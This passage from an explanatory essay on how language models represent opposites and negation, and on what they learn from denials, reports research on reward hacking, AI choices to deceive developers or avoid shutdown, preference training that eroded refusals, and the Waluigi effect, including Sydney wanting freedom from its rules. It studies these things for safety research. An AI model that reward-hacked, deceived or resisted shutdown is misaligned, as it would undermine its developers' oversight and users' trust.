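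Kindness and cruelty fit this description fairly well. The words "kind" and "cruel" appear in similar contexts, but few replies are both kind and cruel. However, few replies contain both a cake recipe and a tax calculation, and those are not opposites. The five features in the first experiment had no special relationship, yet four of them formed antipodal pairs. So a shared line could just be a way to save space. Elhage and colleagues also say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that this account of superposition is incomplete for realistic text, in which many features are correlated.

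Researchers have since found antipodal pairs in real language models, often using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a list of thousands. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active unusually often, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Most of those active on more than 30% of tokens had a partner pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction.

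The two ends of these lines often had no fixed meaning. In one text, a pair of latents seemed to track "casino facts" and "looking for a buyer"; in another, the same pair seemed to track healthcare and a press conference. Pushing the activations towards one end made the model write about the topic that end stood for in the current text. But a language model judging the results could not tell which end they matched in 53% to 80% of cases when it used examples from other texts, compared with 2% to 5% when it used examples from the same text. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a line may track which topic is currently active, in which case its two signs would not have opposite meanings.

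Standard SAEs make it harder to tell how common two-sided concepts are, because their latents can be positive or zero but never negative. Such an SAE needs two latents to represent both signs of one direction. *AbsTopK* (2025) argues that this splits concepts such as sentiment into separate positive and negative latents, and proposes latents that can take either sign. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), signed latents reduced the error by about 30% to 40% on some artificial data, but increased it on activations from both real models tested. The increase is weak evidence against the idea that most concepts in real models have two signs, because differences in how the SAEs were trained could also explain it.

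Ignoring signs can also lead researchers to credit an SAE with finding a feature that it missed. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy network in which one latent matched two antipodal features almost perfectly when signs were ignored. The latent was active whenever the feature with the matching sign was present, but never when the other was.

### Truth and the word "not"

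"Paris is not in France" is false because Paris is in France and the sentence denies it. Let f be 1 if the underlying fact holds and −1 if it doesn't, and let p be 1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. The truth of the sentence is then f × p:

| Sentence | f | p | f × p |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | 1 | 1 | 1 (true) |
| "Paris is in Spain" | −1 | 1 | −1 (false) |
| "Paris is not in France" | 1 | −1 | −1 (false) |
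| "Paris is not in Spain" | −1 | −1 | 1 (true) |

This pattern is an exclusive-or: the sentence is true if the fact holds or the sentence is negated, but not both. No weighted sum of f and p can reproduce it. Suppose the score af + bp + c were above zero for true sentences and below zero for false ones. The scores of the two true sentences add up to 2c, and so do the scores of the two false sentences, so c would have to be both positive and negative.

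Two neurons are enough to solve the problem. ReLU(f + p − 1) + ReLU(−f − p − 1) equals 1 for both true sentences and 0 for both false ones. A model can therefore easily compute the truth of a negated sentence, but a linear probe can find the result only after some layer has computed it.

The same difficulty appears in an experiment that Lee and colleagues describe, on a small model trained on records of Othello, a board game played with black and white pieces. Linear probes were only 62% to 75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but 99% accurate at telling "my" pieces from "yours". A piece's colour depends on both whose piece it is and which side is about to move, which is another exclusive-or. Although black and white are as natural a pair of opposites as mine and yours, only mine and yours had a clear direction in the model.

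Azaria and Mitchell built an early lie detector by training a classifier to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, but Levinstein and Herrmann showed that it failed on negated statements. Its training examples were all plain statements, for which f and f × p are equal, so it could not learn the difference between "this sentence is true" and "the underlying fact holds". *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Sam Marks and Max Tegmark, found that probes generalised better when their training data included statements and their opposites, and when the model was larger. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

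Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures with two directions. They approximated the activation for a statement as

μ + τG + τpP,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 or −1 as before. G is a general truth direction, which always points from false to true. P points from false to true for plain statements, but from true to false for negated ones. Since τ equals f × p, τp is simply f, so P can be read as the direction for the underlying fact. In LLaMA3-8B, a true statement scored higher than a false one along G about 98% of the time, whether or not the statements contained "not". A lie detector based on these directions was 94% accurate.

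The formula also predicts when a probe trained on plain statements will fail on negated ones. Such a probe points along G + P, while true and false negated statements differ along G − P. If G and P are at right angles, the probe separates negated statements in proportion to |G|² − |P|². It works if G is longer, can't separate them if G and P are equally long, and mislabels nearly all of them if P is much longer.

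All three cases seem to occur at different depths. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, the probes almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. At layer 7, P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and G only about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues studied in the closely related LLaMA3-8B, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, G was dominant and the probes also worked on negated statements.

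The model thus seems to represent the underlying fact first and the truth of the whole sentence later. By the middle layers, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" lie at opposite ends of one line, but the model needs some computation to put them there. This pattern holds best for simple facts. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions for arithmetic appeared later, and that instructions in the prompt could change them.

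Marks has also reported that language models represent exclusive-ors of other features, which could make probes unreliable in ways that are hard to anticipate. For instance, if every training example is in English, "true" gives the same answers as "either true or in French, but not both", so a probe could learn the second and fail on French sentences. Bürger and colleagues' truth direction did generalise to German, which is reassuring, but it could still be a mixture of several more specific features.

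Models also combine signs when they compare two sentences. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave models an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and asked whether a claim had to be true. When both sentences describe the same event, the answer depends only on whether their signs agree; otherwise, the signs shouldn't matter. Three of the seven models got over 85% right on every test. When Qwen3-8B was given three assumptions, adding or removing "not" in the relevant one changed the gap between the logits for "true" and "false" by 14.3 on average, compared with 0.4 for an irrelevant one.

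The researchers then replaced part of the model's activation with the same part from another prompt, to change only the sign of the claim. This gave the predicted answer at least 88% of the time in Qwen3-8B, even in the hardest version of the test. But the part they replaced had 64 dimensions, so the experiment does not show that the model stores the sign along a single direction.

### Subtracting a trait's direction

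Steering tests whether a direction affects what a model does. Researchers add the direction, multiplied by a number α, to the model's activations as it generates text. A negative α subtracts the direction. If kindness and cruelty are one direction with two signs, subtracting enough of the kindness direction should make the model's output cruel.

However, a model can also become cruel under steering if it stores the two traits separately. Suppose neutral text sits at zero, and consider what happens to a kind reply:

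| How the model stores the traits | Direction subtracted | Subtracted once | Subtracted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line: kind at 1, cruel at −1 | kind − neutral = 1 | 0 (neutral) | −1 (cruel) |
| One line: kind at 1, cruel at −1 | kind − cruel = 2 | −1 (cruel) | −3 (far beyond cruel) |
| Two axes: kind at (1, 0), cruel at (0, 1) | kind − neutral = (1, 0) | (0, 0) (neutral) | (−1, 0) (unfamiliar) |
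| Two axes: kind at (1, 0), cruel at (0, 1) | kind − cruel = (1, −1) | (0, 1) (cruel) | (−1, 2) (unfamiliar) |

Subtracting "kind minus cruel" once produces cruelty whether the two traits share an axis or have separate ones, because the researchers used examples of cruelty to make the direction. Subtracting "kind minus neutral" is a better test. If the traits have separate axes, this subtraction first removes kindness and then pushes the activations into a range they rarely reach, where the model may write nonsense.

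In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried steering with directions for ten personality traits that form five opposing pairs. They found the directions using Chen and colleagues' persona vectors method. For each trait, a language model writes five pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other suppressing it. The direction is the difference between the average activations under the two kinds of prompt. Directions for opposing traits had strongly negative cosine similarities, as we would expect if opposites shared one direction with two signs. But a prompt that suppresses "outgoing" may well describe someone solitary, so the method could be partly responsible for this result.

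GPT-4.1-mini scored how strongly the steered replies showed each trait, from 0 to 100. These are the results for three of the pairs:

| Trait | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
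| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

Subtracting a direction always weakened the trait but often left much of it. The model was still fairly compassionate after one unit of compassion was subtracted, and even adding two units of self-interest made it only slightly selfish. The results for dependable and careless were also uneven. Subtracting "dependable" once lowered the dependable score from 93.5 to 68.9, while adding "careless" once raised the careless score from 2.8 to 83.8. Feng and colleagues attribute this unevenness to training, which had already made the model about as dependable as it could be and had made it resist selfishness. Different scoring rules for each trait may also contribute. A lower compassion score can also mean that the model has become either selfish or indifferent.

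A personality questionnaire gave somewhat better evidence that opposites share a direction, because its scales run from one trait to its opposite. As the steering strength α increased from −1 to 2, the scores for nearly every trait changed roughly in proportion. Steering with "outgoing minus solitary" also raised extraversion more than steering with "outgoing" alone, so subtracting "solitary" seems to make a model more outgoing.

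Subtracting a latent's direction can produce something other than the obvious opposite of what adding it produces. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined SAE latents in GPT-4o, including one that was especially active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. GPT-5 described the model's answers as "clear, neutral, practical advice" when researchers added this latent's direction, and as "creative, abstract, and whimsical" when they subtracted it. One might have expected subtraction to produce bad advice or a hostile assistant instead.

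This makes sense if the latent distinguishes practical explanations from other kinds of writing, since the text least like a practical explanation may well be a whimsical story. The researchers chose this latent because its activation fell most when fine-tuning on bad advice made the model harmful. But the SAE had learned the latent's direction by reconstructing the base model's activations. Since standard SAE latents are never negative, the comparison could show only that this latent was less active in the harmful model, not what the opposite direction represents.

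The same asymmetry appeared in other latents. OpenAI found several that could restore good behaviour in a model that fine-tuning had made harmful. Many of these had only a limited ability to make the original model harmful when subtracted, whereas latents for harmful personas could shift a model toward either harmful or good behaviour. Subtracting helpfulness therefore doesn't have the same effect as adding harmfulness, at least along these directions.

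### Subtracting a fine-tuning update

Steering changes activations, but researchers can also subtract something from a model's weights. If W is a model's weights before fine-tuning and W′ its weights afterwards, the difference W′ − W is sometimes called a task vector. Adding it to W reproduces the fine-tuned model. Subtracting it gives

W − λ(W′ − W),

where λ sets the size of the step. Researchers have used this method to remove unwanted behaviour. For example, they fine-tune a model on toxic text and then subtract the update from the original model to make it less toxic.

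Subtracting the update usually just removes the behaviour, without making the model unusually polite, and a simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the original model writes something toxic 1% of the time, and fine-tuning raises this to 50%. The odds of a toxic reply rise 99-fold, from 1:99 to 1:1. If subtracting the update has exactly the reverse effect on the logits, it divides the original odds by 99, and toxic replies fall to about 0.01%. The other replies were already 99% of the total, so their share hardly changes, and nothing in the calculation makes the polite ones among them more common than the neutral ones.

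The result is different if the original model is evenly split between two alternatives. Suppose it gives half of its stories cheerful endings and half gloomy ones, and fine-tuning makes 99% of the endings cheerful. Reversing that change in the logits would make 99% of them gloomy. So the same subtraction can remove a behaviour or replace it with its opposite, depending on what the original model would otherwise have written. This calculation is only a rough guide to real models, because reversing the weight update only approximately reverses the change in the logits, and the approximation gets worse as the update gets larger.

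## What does a model learn from text that denies, forbids or rejects something?

Developers can try to teach a model that a claim is false, or that it should not do something, by training it on text that says so, but the results are uneven. Models can absorb a false claim from documents that carry a warning that it is false. Training a model to reject one answer can also raise the probability of an answer that means the opposite of the one its developers wanted. But training on documents about AIs that decline to misbehave does seem to make misbehaviour rarer.

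### Why training on a denial differs from reading one

If a prompt contains the sentence "It is false that cakes should bake at 450°F", the model can use the whole sentence when it answers a question about cakes. Attention can connect "false" to the claim, although models sometimes give such words too little weight. If the sentence is in the training data instead, every token counts towards the loss, so the model learns to predict "false" but also to predict "450" after "cakes should bake at". When a user later asks how hot the oven should be, the prompt doesn't include the words "it is false that".

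A simple calculation suggests why the model might learn to predict "450" even without a denial, although in principle it could learn to do so only after one. Suppose training can adjust two numbers: a, which raises the logit of "450" in any text about baking cakes, and b, which raises it only after a denial. If every training document about cakes contains the denial, a and b have the same effect on the loss, so training raises them equally. If "450" starts at 1% and its logit has to rise by 6, a and b each contribute 3. The probability of "450" then rises to about 80% after a denial and to about 17% without one, although no document sincerely recommended that temperature. Documents that give the right temperature would lower a, so the outcome also depends on the rest of the data.

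*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) directly compares putting a false fact in a model's prompt with training the model on it. When the fact was in the prompt, Qwen3-8B often went along with it but nearly always mentioned where it came from. On simple questions, only 9% of its replies used the fact without citing the prompt. The researchers also used a refined version of the logit lens to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers. These words appeared much more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it didn't, but training a model on documents that asserted the same fact produced no such increase.

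This difference between prompts and training isn't fixed. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on documents about 10,000 false facts, placing a prompt that stated the relevant fact before each document. When the model was then given new false facts in a prompt, it used them without citing the prompt in 86% of its replies to simple questions. So models can learn to treat what a prompt says as true, although this one still gave up its claims under pressure more readily than models trained on a single fact.

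### False facts with a warning label

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply models believe false facts learned in training. The 24 facts ranged from plausible, such as a golfer rejecting a move to another league, to egregious, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each fact, another model generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

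A model may repeat a claim without believing it in any deeper sense, so the researchers did more than ask direct questions. In one test, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven to see whether it would use the wrong temperature. In others, they told it that its training had included something false, or had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. The model kept to most of the plausible facts throughout these tests, but was more easily moved from the egregious ones. If the researchers put a fact in the prompt instead of the training data, the model often abandoned it when challenged.

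The researchers then put a warning at the top of every document, saying that it was synthetic and that its purpose was to make models believe something false. Another version of the warning also identified the false parts. Both warnings weakened the model's belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on its belief in the plausible ones. Yet the model could easily recognise the documents as false when asked whether they were trustworthy. Either it did not use this ability during training, or it did and learned the claims anyway.

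One variation did prevent the model from learning the false facts. The researchers trained it on conversations whose system prompt set out the facts and told it to pretend that they were true. Without that prompt, the model went back to giving the true answers. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary, truthful character. The prompt also supplied the facts, so the model may have copied them instead of learning them. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because the longer warning also summarised the facts and did much less to prevent learning. The instruction to pretend was also less effective in documents than in conversations.

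The study is good evidence that labeling a document as false does not reliably stop a model from learning its claims, but it did not test every kind of denial. Each document asserted the false claim at length after the warning. A document that explained why cakes do not bake at 450°F, and gave 350°F instead, would train the model to predict quite different words.

The evidence from the models' activations is also less clear than the evidence from their behaviour. Ordinary truth probes mostly classified the false facts as true, whether the model had learned them in training or only read them in a prompt. This finding fits poorly with Sutradhar and Roger's result for prompts, though the two studies used different models and methods.

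### Learning which sources to trust

Models can learn to discount a source if the training data give them a reason to. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed this with a small artificial task. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and trained Pythia-2.8B, a fairly small open model, in two stages:

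1. The model saw definitions, such as "xyz" standing for Cleopatra, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings, or tags. After the first tag, the definition always matched the answers. After the second, it never did: "abc" might stand for Socrates in the definition while the answers described someone who lived in the UK.
2. The model saw definitions of new aliases with the same two tags, but no questions about them.

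After the second stage, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The tags were random strings, so the model could have learned the difference between them only from the first stage. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions with different random choices, and it grew with model size.

In the first stage, however, the model did slightly worse on aliases with an unreliable definition than on aliases with no definition. It had therefore learned some of the false definitions, even though they contradicted the answers in its training data.

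In a side experiment, the researchers skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". When asked who an alias referred to, the model gave the name in the definition more often if the definition used "is" rather than "is not". But definitions with "is" had no such advantage on questions about attributes, such as the country where the person lived. So this model partly distinguished an identity from its denial when asked about it directly, but not when asked about facts that followed from the identity.

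One possible explanation concerns how training on one text affects the loss on another. Let g(d) be the gradient for a definition, which is the direction in which changing the weights would raise its loss fastest, and let g(q) be the gradient for a related question. A small training step of size η on the definition changes the question's loss by about

−η g(d) · g(q).

Learning the definition also helps with the question if the two gradients point in similar directions, which makes their product positive, but not if they are at right angles. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that, after the first stage, gradients for definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with those for the matching questions. A linear probe on the model's activations as it answered could not predict which tag an alias had carried. The model therefore seems to discount an unreliable source's claim when learning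 it, rather than store the claim with a note that the source is unreliable. The researchers had no conclusive explanation for this discount.

This may also help explain why the warnings in Slocum and colleagues' documents had so little effect. Nothing in that training showed the model that claims under such a warning would not help it predict other text. Slocum and colleagues also found that citing well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none made no clear difference.

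### Retracted papers

Scientific retractions are a natural case of denial, and the claim and its withdrawal usually appear in separate documents. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile papers that journals had retracted before October 2023, early enough for the models' training data to include news of the retractions. The models could not search the web. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of the papers as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%.

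The models had learned something about retractions, since they described only about 0.1% of unretracted papers as retracted. All three recognised the same 14 retracted papers. If they had guessed independently at the same rates, they would have agreed on fewer than one. But when they recognised a retraction, they often gave the wrong reasons.

These figures don't show that the models believe the papers' findings. Many of the wrong answers cited the lack of any sign of a retraction in the title and abstract, so the models may have been relying on the prompt rather than on what they learned in training. Retraction notices may also be much rarer in the training data than discussion of the original papers. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of a model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, confidently repeating an invalidated claim, but that is only one case.

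### Documents about what an AI does not do

The evidence so far concerns facts, but denials of behaviour seem to work better, at least when they also describe what the AI does instead. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) reports an experiment at Anthropic on reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers wrote one set of documents in which Claude often does this and another in which Claude never does and aims to fulfil the user's intent. Neither set contained demonstrations. They fine-tuned several pretrained models on each set, then gave them a private scratchpad for reasoning and tasks where reward hacking could earn a high score.

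These are the results for the largest model in the main series, which the researchers call XL, and for a separate Haiku model:

| Model and measure | Before (%) | After "Claude does this" (%) | After "Claude never does this" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL: reward hacking | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| XL: reasoning about reward | 0.5 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Haiku: reward hacking | 4.1 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Haiku: reasoning about reward | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

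The "never" documents reduced cheating slightly, but they also made the models reason more about how to get reward, which a developer who measured only cheating would have missed. The researchers think this is because some of those documents argued that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. If so, the models learned to care about reward from text meant to discourage cheating to get it.

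In the smallest model, the "never" documents did not reduce reward hacking, perhaps because that model struggled to stay on task at all. Further training of the kind that turns a model into an assistant removed most of the effects, including the worst behaviour. The researchers called the work preliminary, and they used an unusually large amount of text, with 92 million tokens in the "never" set alone.

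Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger effect in a larger study, *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied what the training data contained about AI. They tested the models with questions that offered an AI two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. For some questions, they wrote thousands of documents in which an AI faced a similar situation, took the good action and explained why it had avoided the other. They trained a comparison model on documents in which the AI took the bad action. The added documents made up about 1% of the training data.

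| Training data | Bad action, questions with matching documents (%) | Bad action, other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about bad actions added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about good actions added | 9 | 6 |

The documents about good actions also discussed the bad ones, but this did not make the model more likely to choose the bad ones. Training on these documents worked better than removing most text about AI. The result probably differs from the one for false facts because of which words the training rewarded. A false document with a warning at the top still consists mostly of the false claim, whereas in these documents the AI chooses the good action. Even a model that learned nothing from the explanations could still learn that AIs usually choose the good action.

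Tice and colleagues did not compare these documents with ones that described only the good action, so the results do not isolate the effect of the denial. Choosing between two written options is also easier than behaving well during a long task. But the models also improved on questions that had no matching documents, which suggests that they had learned more than a list of answers.

### How rejecting "Never" can produce "Yes"

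Preference training directly marks which response a model should reject. But DPO rewards only the gap between the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so both can fall as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability then goes to other responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and shows that the probability sometimes moves to responses that mean the opposite of the preferred one.

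Their simplest experiment trained a model on one-word answers to a single prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1% on average, and "Yes" became much more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" also reduced the probability of "Yes", from 99% to 3%, but the probability shifted to harmless variants such as "yes" without a capital.

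The reason lies in how a model computes logits. Let h be the vector that the model has computed by the end of the prompt. Each token z has its own vector W(z), and its logit is the product W(z) · h. The gap between two tokens' log probabilities is the gap between their logits:

ln p(No) − ln p(Never) = (W(No) − W(Never)) · h.

The fastest way to increase this gap by changing h is to move h in the direction W(No) − W(Never). Doing so changes the logit of any other token z in proportion to

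W(z) · (W(No) − W(Never)).

A token can therefore gain from the training without appearing in it. For a made-up example, suppose the vectors have two coordinates, the first of which runs from no to yes. Let "No" be (−2, 0), "Never" be (−3, −1) and "Yes" be (2, 0). "Never" is a stronger no than "No", so subtracting it from "No" gives (1, 1), which points partly towards yes. If h starts at (−1, 3) and training adds (1, 1) at each step, the probabilities change as follows:

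| Token | Logits: start, one step, two steps | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 2, 0, −2 | 86.7% | 49.5% | 1.8% |
| "Never" | 0, −4, −8 | 11.7% | 0.9% | under 0.1% |
| "Yes" | −2, 0, 2 | 1.6% | 49.5% | 98.2% |

The gap between the logits of "No" and "Never" grows from 2 to 4 and then to 6, so training is succeeding by the standard of its objective. But both answers disagreed with the statement, and subtracting one from the other removed that shared disagreement. If the rejected answer had been "Yes", the difference would have been (−4, 0), and the same method would have strengthened "No".

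Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, and training changes the tokens' vectors as well as h. Razin and colleagues account for both in their analysis. They find that the difference between two similar tokens' vectors often has a large part at right angles to the preferred token's vector. That part doesn't raise the preferred token's score, but it can raise the scores of unrelated or opposite tokens.

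For longer responses, the vectors that the model computes along the way matter too. Let H⁺ be the sum of these vectors over the preferred response and H⁻ the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues measure the risk by

H⁺ · H⁻ − |H⁺|².

The score is higher when the model represents the two responses similarly. On two standard preference datasets, the score identified the examples that caused the most displacement, but counting the differences in wording did not.

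This can undermine safety training. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe requests, then trained it to prefer refusals. Because the model already refused most of the time, both responses were refusals for over 70% of the requests, a pair much like "No" and "Never". Training cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training only on the 5% of examples with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall. Adding a term that directly rewards the preferred response also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than selecting examples did.

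DPO often improves models at general tasks, where the probability lost through likelihood displacement probably goes to responses that are just as good. Likelihood displacement therefore does not mean that rejecting an answer usually promotes its opposite. The danger is greatest when developers contrast two similar responses and a harmful alternative is nearby. Contrasting a refusal with a harmful answer is safer than contrasting two similar refusals.

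### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to remove

If bad examples can teach bad behaviour, developers might prefer to remove them from pretraining. However, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that models trained on heavily filtered text, which wrote the least toxic output, were also the worst at recognising toxicity.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether a model that knows more about toxicity is easier to make civil. They trained versions of OLMo-1B on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, which made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity. These are the average toxicity scores, out of 100, on prompts from a dataset about demographic groups:

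| Treatment | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model without treatment and less toxic after every treatment, although fine-tuning made little difference. Steering harms a model's ability to predict ordinary text, but weak steering of the 4chan model gave lower toxicity than strong steering of the clean model and did less harm to its predictions. The benefit of steering was greatest when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data, and shrank beyond that.

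Li and colleagues attribute this to how the model stores toxicity. If a concept is rare in the training data, its direction may overlap with those of unrelated concepts. If the toxicity direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the direction for something useful, such as slang, subtracting one unit of toxicity also removes 0.8 units of slang. If more toxic examples reduce the similarity to 0.2, the side effect is only a quarter as large. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature's greatest overlap with any other shrank as its share of the data grew. Probes also detected toxicity somewhat more accurately in OLMo-1B after the model was trained on 4chan data, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

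The treatments made the model less toxic, but the scores do not show whether it became unusually polite. The improvement also depends on applying the treatment. Without steering, an automated attack got harmful output from the 4chan model 82% of the time, about the same as the 80% for the clean model. With strong steering, the rates were 38.5% for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean model. A cleaner toxicity direction would presumably also help someone add toxicity.

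It is unclear how far the result extends beyond toxicity and small models. Tice and colleagues found a similar effect with documents about misbehaving AIs. After the same assistant training, the model trained on more of these documents chose bad actions less often than the model trained on ordinary data, and they suggest that Li and colleagues' explanation may apply. But the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose bad actions least often, and adding the bad documents in other ways caused a lasting increase in misalignment.

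## Does training a good character make its opposite easier to reach?

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023) defines the Waluigi effect as the claim that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite. Testing this means comparing the model before and after that training. A user who talks a chatbot into being cruel has not demonstrated the effect, because the base model might have needed less persuasion.

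Besides the argument about traits and signs, Nardo gives two explanations, which concern what usually happens in stories, and in places that have rules.

### Bob and the croissants

Nardo's example is a chatbot that is supposed to dislike croissants. Its developer writes a dialogue in which Alice questions Bob, who says that he hates croissants, and the model continues the text as Bob. Someone who came across this dialogue in a novel might wonder why Alice was questioning Bob about croissants. Bob might live under a regime that controls what people eat for breakfast, in which case he could be lying to its police and might lead an uprising by the end of the book. Or the book might be a romantic comedy in which Bob just doesn't like croissants.

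The model cannot tell which Bob it is writing, so Nardo treats its predictions as a weighted mixture of both. Each possible character starts with some prior probability. After some text, its weight is proportional to

prior probability of the character × probability that the character would have produced the text.

Suppose the model puts 90% of the weight on a sincere Bob and 10% on a Bob who secretly loves croissants. Both would tell Alice that they hate croissants, so his answers to her leave the weights unchanged. Then a stranger invites Bob to join the croissant rebellion. If the sincere Bob would accept 1% of the time and the secret croissant lover 80% of the time, the model writes an acceptance with a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 8.9%. After it writes one, the secret croissant lover has about 90% of the weight.

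One line can therefore change the character almost completely. But Bob's earlier declarations, though they didn't rule out the rebel, did not make him any more likely than he was at the start. The Waluigi effect, as Nardo defines it, requires that asking for an anti-croissant Bob make the rebel more likely.

### Rules and villains

A rule against bad behavior might itself make the opposite character easier to reach. If an online forum has a rule against discussing pink elephants, a visitor will probably conclude that people there like to discuss them. Nardo argues that a model learns this association from its training text and extends it to rules it has never seen, so that an instruction never to insult the user makes insults seem more likely. The resulting character is more a rebel against the rules than an exact opposite of the good character.

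This seems right about how rules appear in text, but rules do work to some extent, and a model can learn that too. In Rana's experiment with one-word answers, banning a word usually made the model less likely to use it, but made it more likely in a minority of cases. The association between rules and violations may explain some of those cases, but it was not usually strong enough to outweigh the ban.

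Nardo's other explanation is that stories pair heroes with villains. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita love dogs, enjoy simple pleasures and want a family. The audience then meets Cruella de Vil, who hates dogs, wants money and furs, and has no children. She would be an unexpected character in most films, but she fits naturally in this one because she is the couple's opposite. A model trained on many stories can likewise predict that a hero's opposite will appear.

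However, Cruella is a different person from Roger, and her arrival doesn't make him cruel. If the assistant plays Roger's part in a conversation, a model that has learned about villains might predict that one will appear as another character, perhaps even as the user. The assistant itself turns bad only in a particular kind of plot. LessWrong's wiki entry *Waluigi Effect* mentions one called "Evil All Along", in which a character who seemed good turns out never to have been. A commenter on Nardo's essay suggested a gentler example, *Green Eggs and Ham*, in which a character refuses a dish so many times that the reader expects him to end up liking it.

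Plots can also reveal that a seemingly bad character is good. Another commenter pointed to gruff characters who turn out to be kind, such as Captain Renault in *Casablanca*. Nardo agreed that a model could write a good character who is only pretending to be bad, but guessed that such characters are improbable. They would also do little to reassure a developer, since they might still give out dangerous information while pretending.

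How a prompt describes a character may affect which plot the model predicts. Nardo observes that calling a character smart and honest tends to improve a model's answers, because correct answers often follow such descriptions in text. Giving the character an IQ of 9,000 does not help, because only fiction describes people like that, and fictional geniuses often do stupid things. Similarly, a prompt that insists too much on an assistant's perfect loyalty may read like the opening of a story about betrayal.

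LessWrong's entry also describes screenshots from February 2023 in which a user asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, to write a story about itself. The chatbot wrote about a Sydney who was bound by rules and wanted to be free of them. This fits the narrative explanation well, but stories usually need conflict, so the request for a story may itself explain why Sydney wasn't written as content to follow its rules.

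### Concepts or plots?

One reader of Nardo's essay could not tell how much of the effect occurs because specifying X makes it easy to specify not-X, and how much occurs because models learn from text full of moral duality. The reader thought a clever experiment could separate the two causes.

Such an experiment needs a trait that no story pairs with its opposite. For example, developers could train an assistant to end every list with its longest item. The opposite would be an assistant that always ends with the shortest. No novel has a hero who puts long items last and a villain who puts short ones there, so if the training makes the opposite easier to get, the concept must be doing the work. The experiment also needs a model whose training text lacks stories in which loyal characters turn out to be traitors. The two explanations then predict different results:

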